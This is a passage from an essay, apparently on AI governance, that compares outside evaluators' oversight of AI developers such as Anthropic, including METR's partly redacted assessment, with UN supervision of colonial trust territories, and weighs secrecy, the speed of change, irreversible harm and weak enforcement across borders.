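The cases are also closely alike in their exemptions for secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

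Anthropic's argument for secrecy is better than most colonial rulers' because a faster race could endanger the public too. But Anthropic also called the information commercially sensitive, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR did see the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, whereas the United States kept UN missions away from Bikini altogether. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything, which would be worthwhile because METR notes that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways.

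The comparison with colonial rule is weaker when it comes to the speed of change. A trust territory could go three years between visits without changing beyond recognition. According to NDTV, METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR's verdict on the July models appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. Evaluating models faster may not be enough, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

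Some of the harm could also be irreversible for everyone. Colonial rule killed people, but their communities survived to vote, negotiate or sue, and Nauru could still take Australia to court 21 years after independence. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave nobody to collect compensation. The deterrence condition applies to a ruler that knows it is committing a breach, but the prospect of a later penalty would not stop a developer that sincerely believed its safeguards worked. A supervisor guarding against honest mistakes needs to find the fault and be able to delay the next step. The evaluators now inside AI companies can find faults but cannot delay the next step.

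Companies are in some ways easier to supervise than states. A government can search a company, fine it or close it, and no company has a veto in the Security Council. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's reports came out, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But it is mainly the company's home country that has these advantages. The Kenyan government has far less power over a Californian company, and the US government may protect that company from foreign supervision, as it did when it stopped British officials from getting early access to American models.

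Rulers and governed people agreed that trusteeship would end when a territory became self-governing or independent, though they disagreed about when that should happen. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent end point for AI, and the capability gap may widen. TANU's supporters also wanted British rule to end, whereas many people want AI companies to keep providing their services. In this respect an AI developer is more like an airline or a bank, which governments supervise for as long as it operates.
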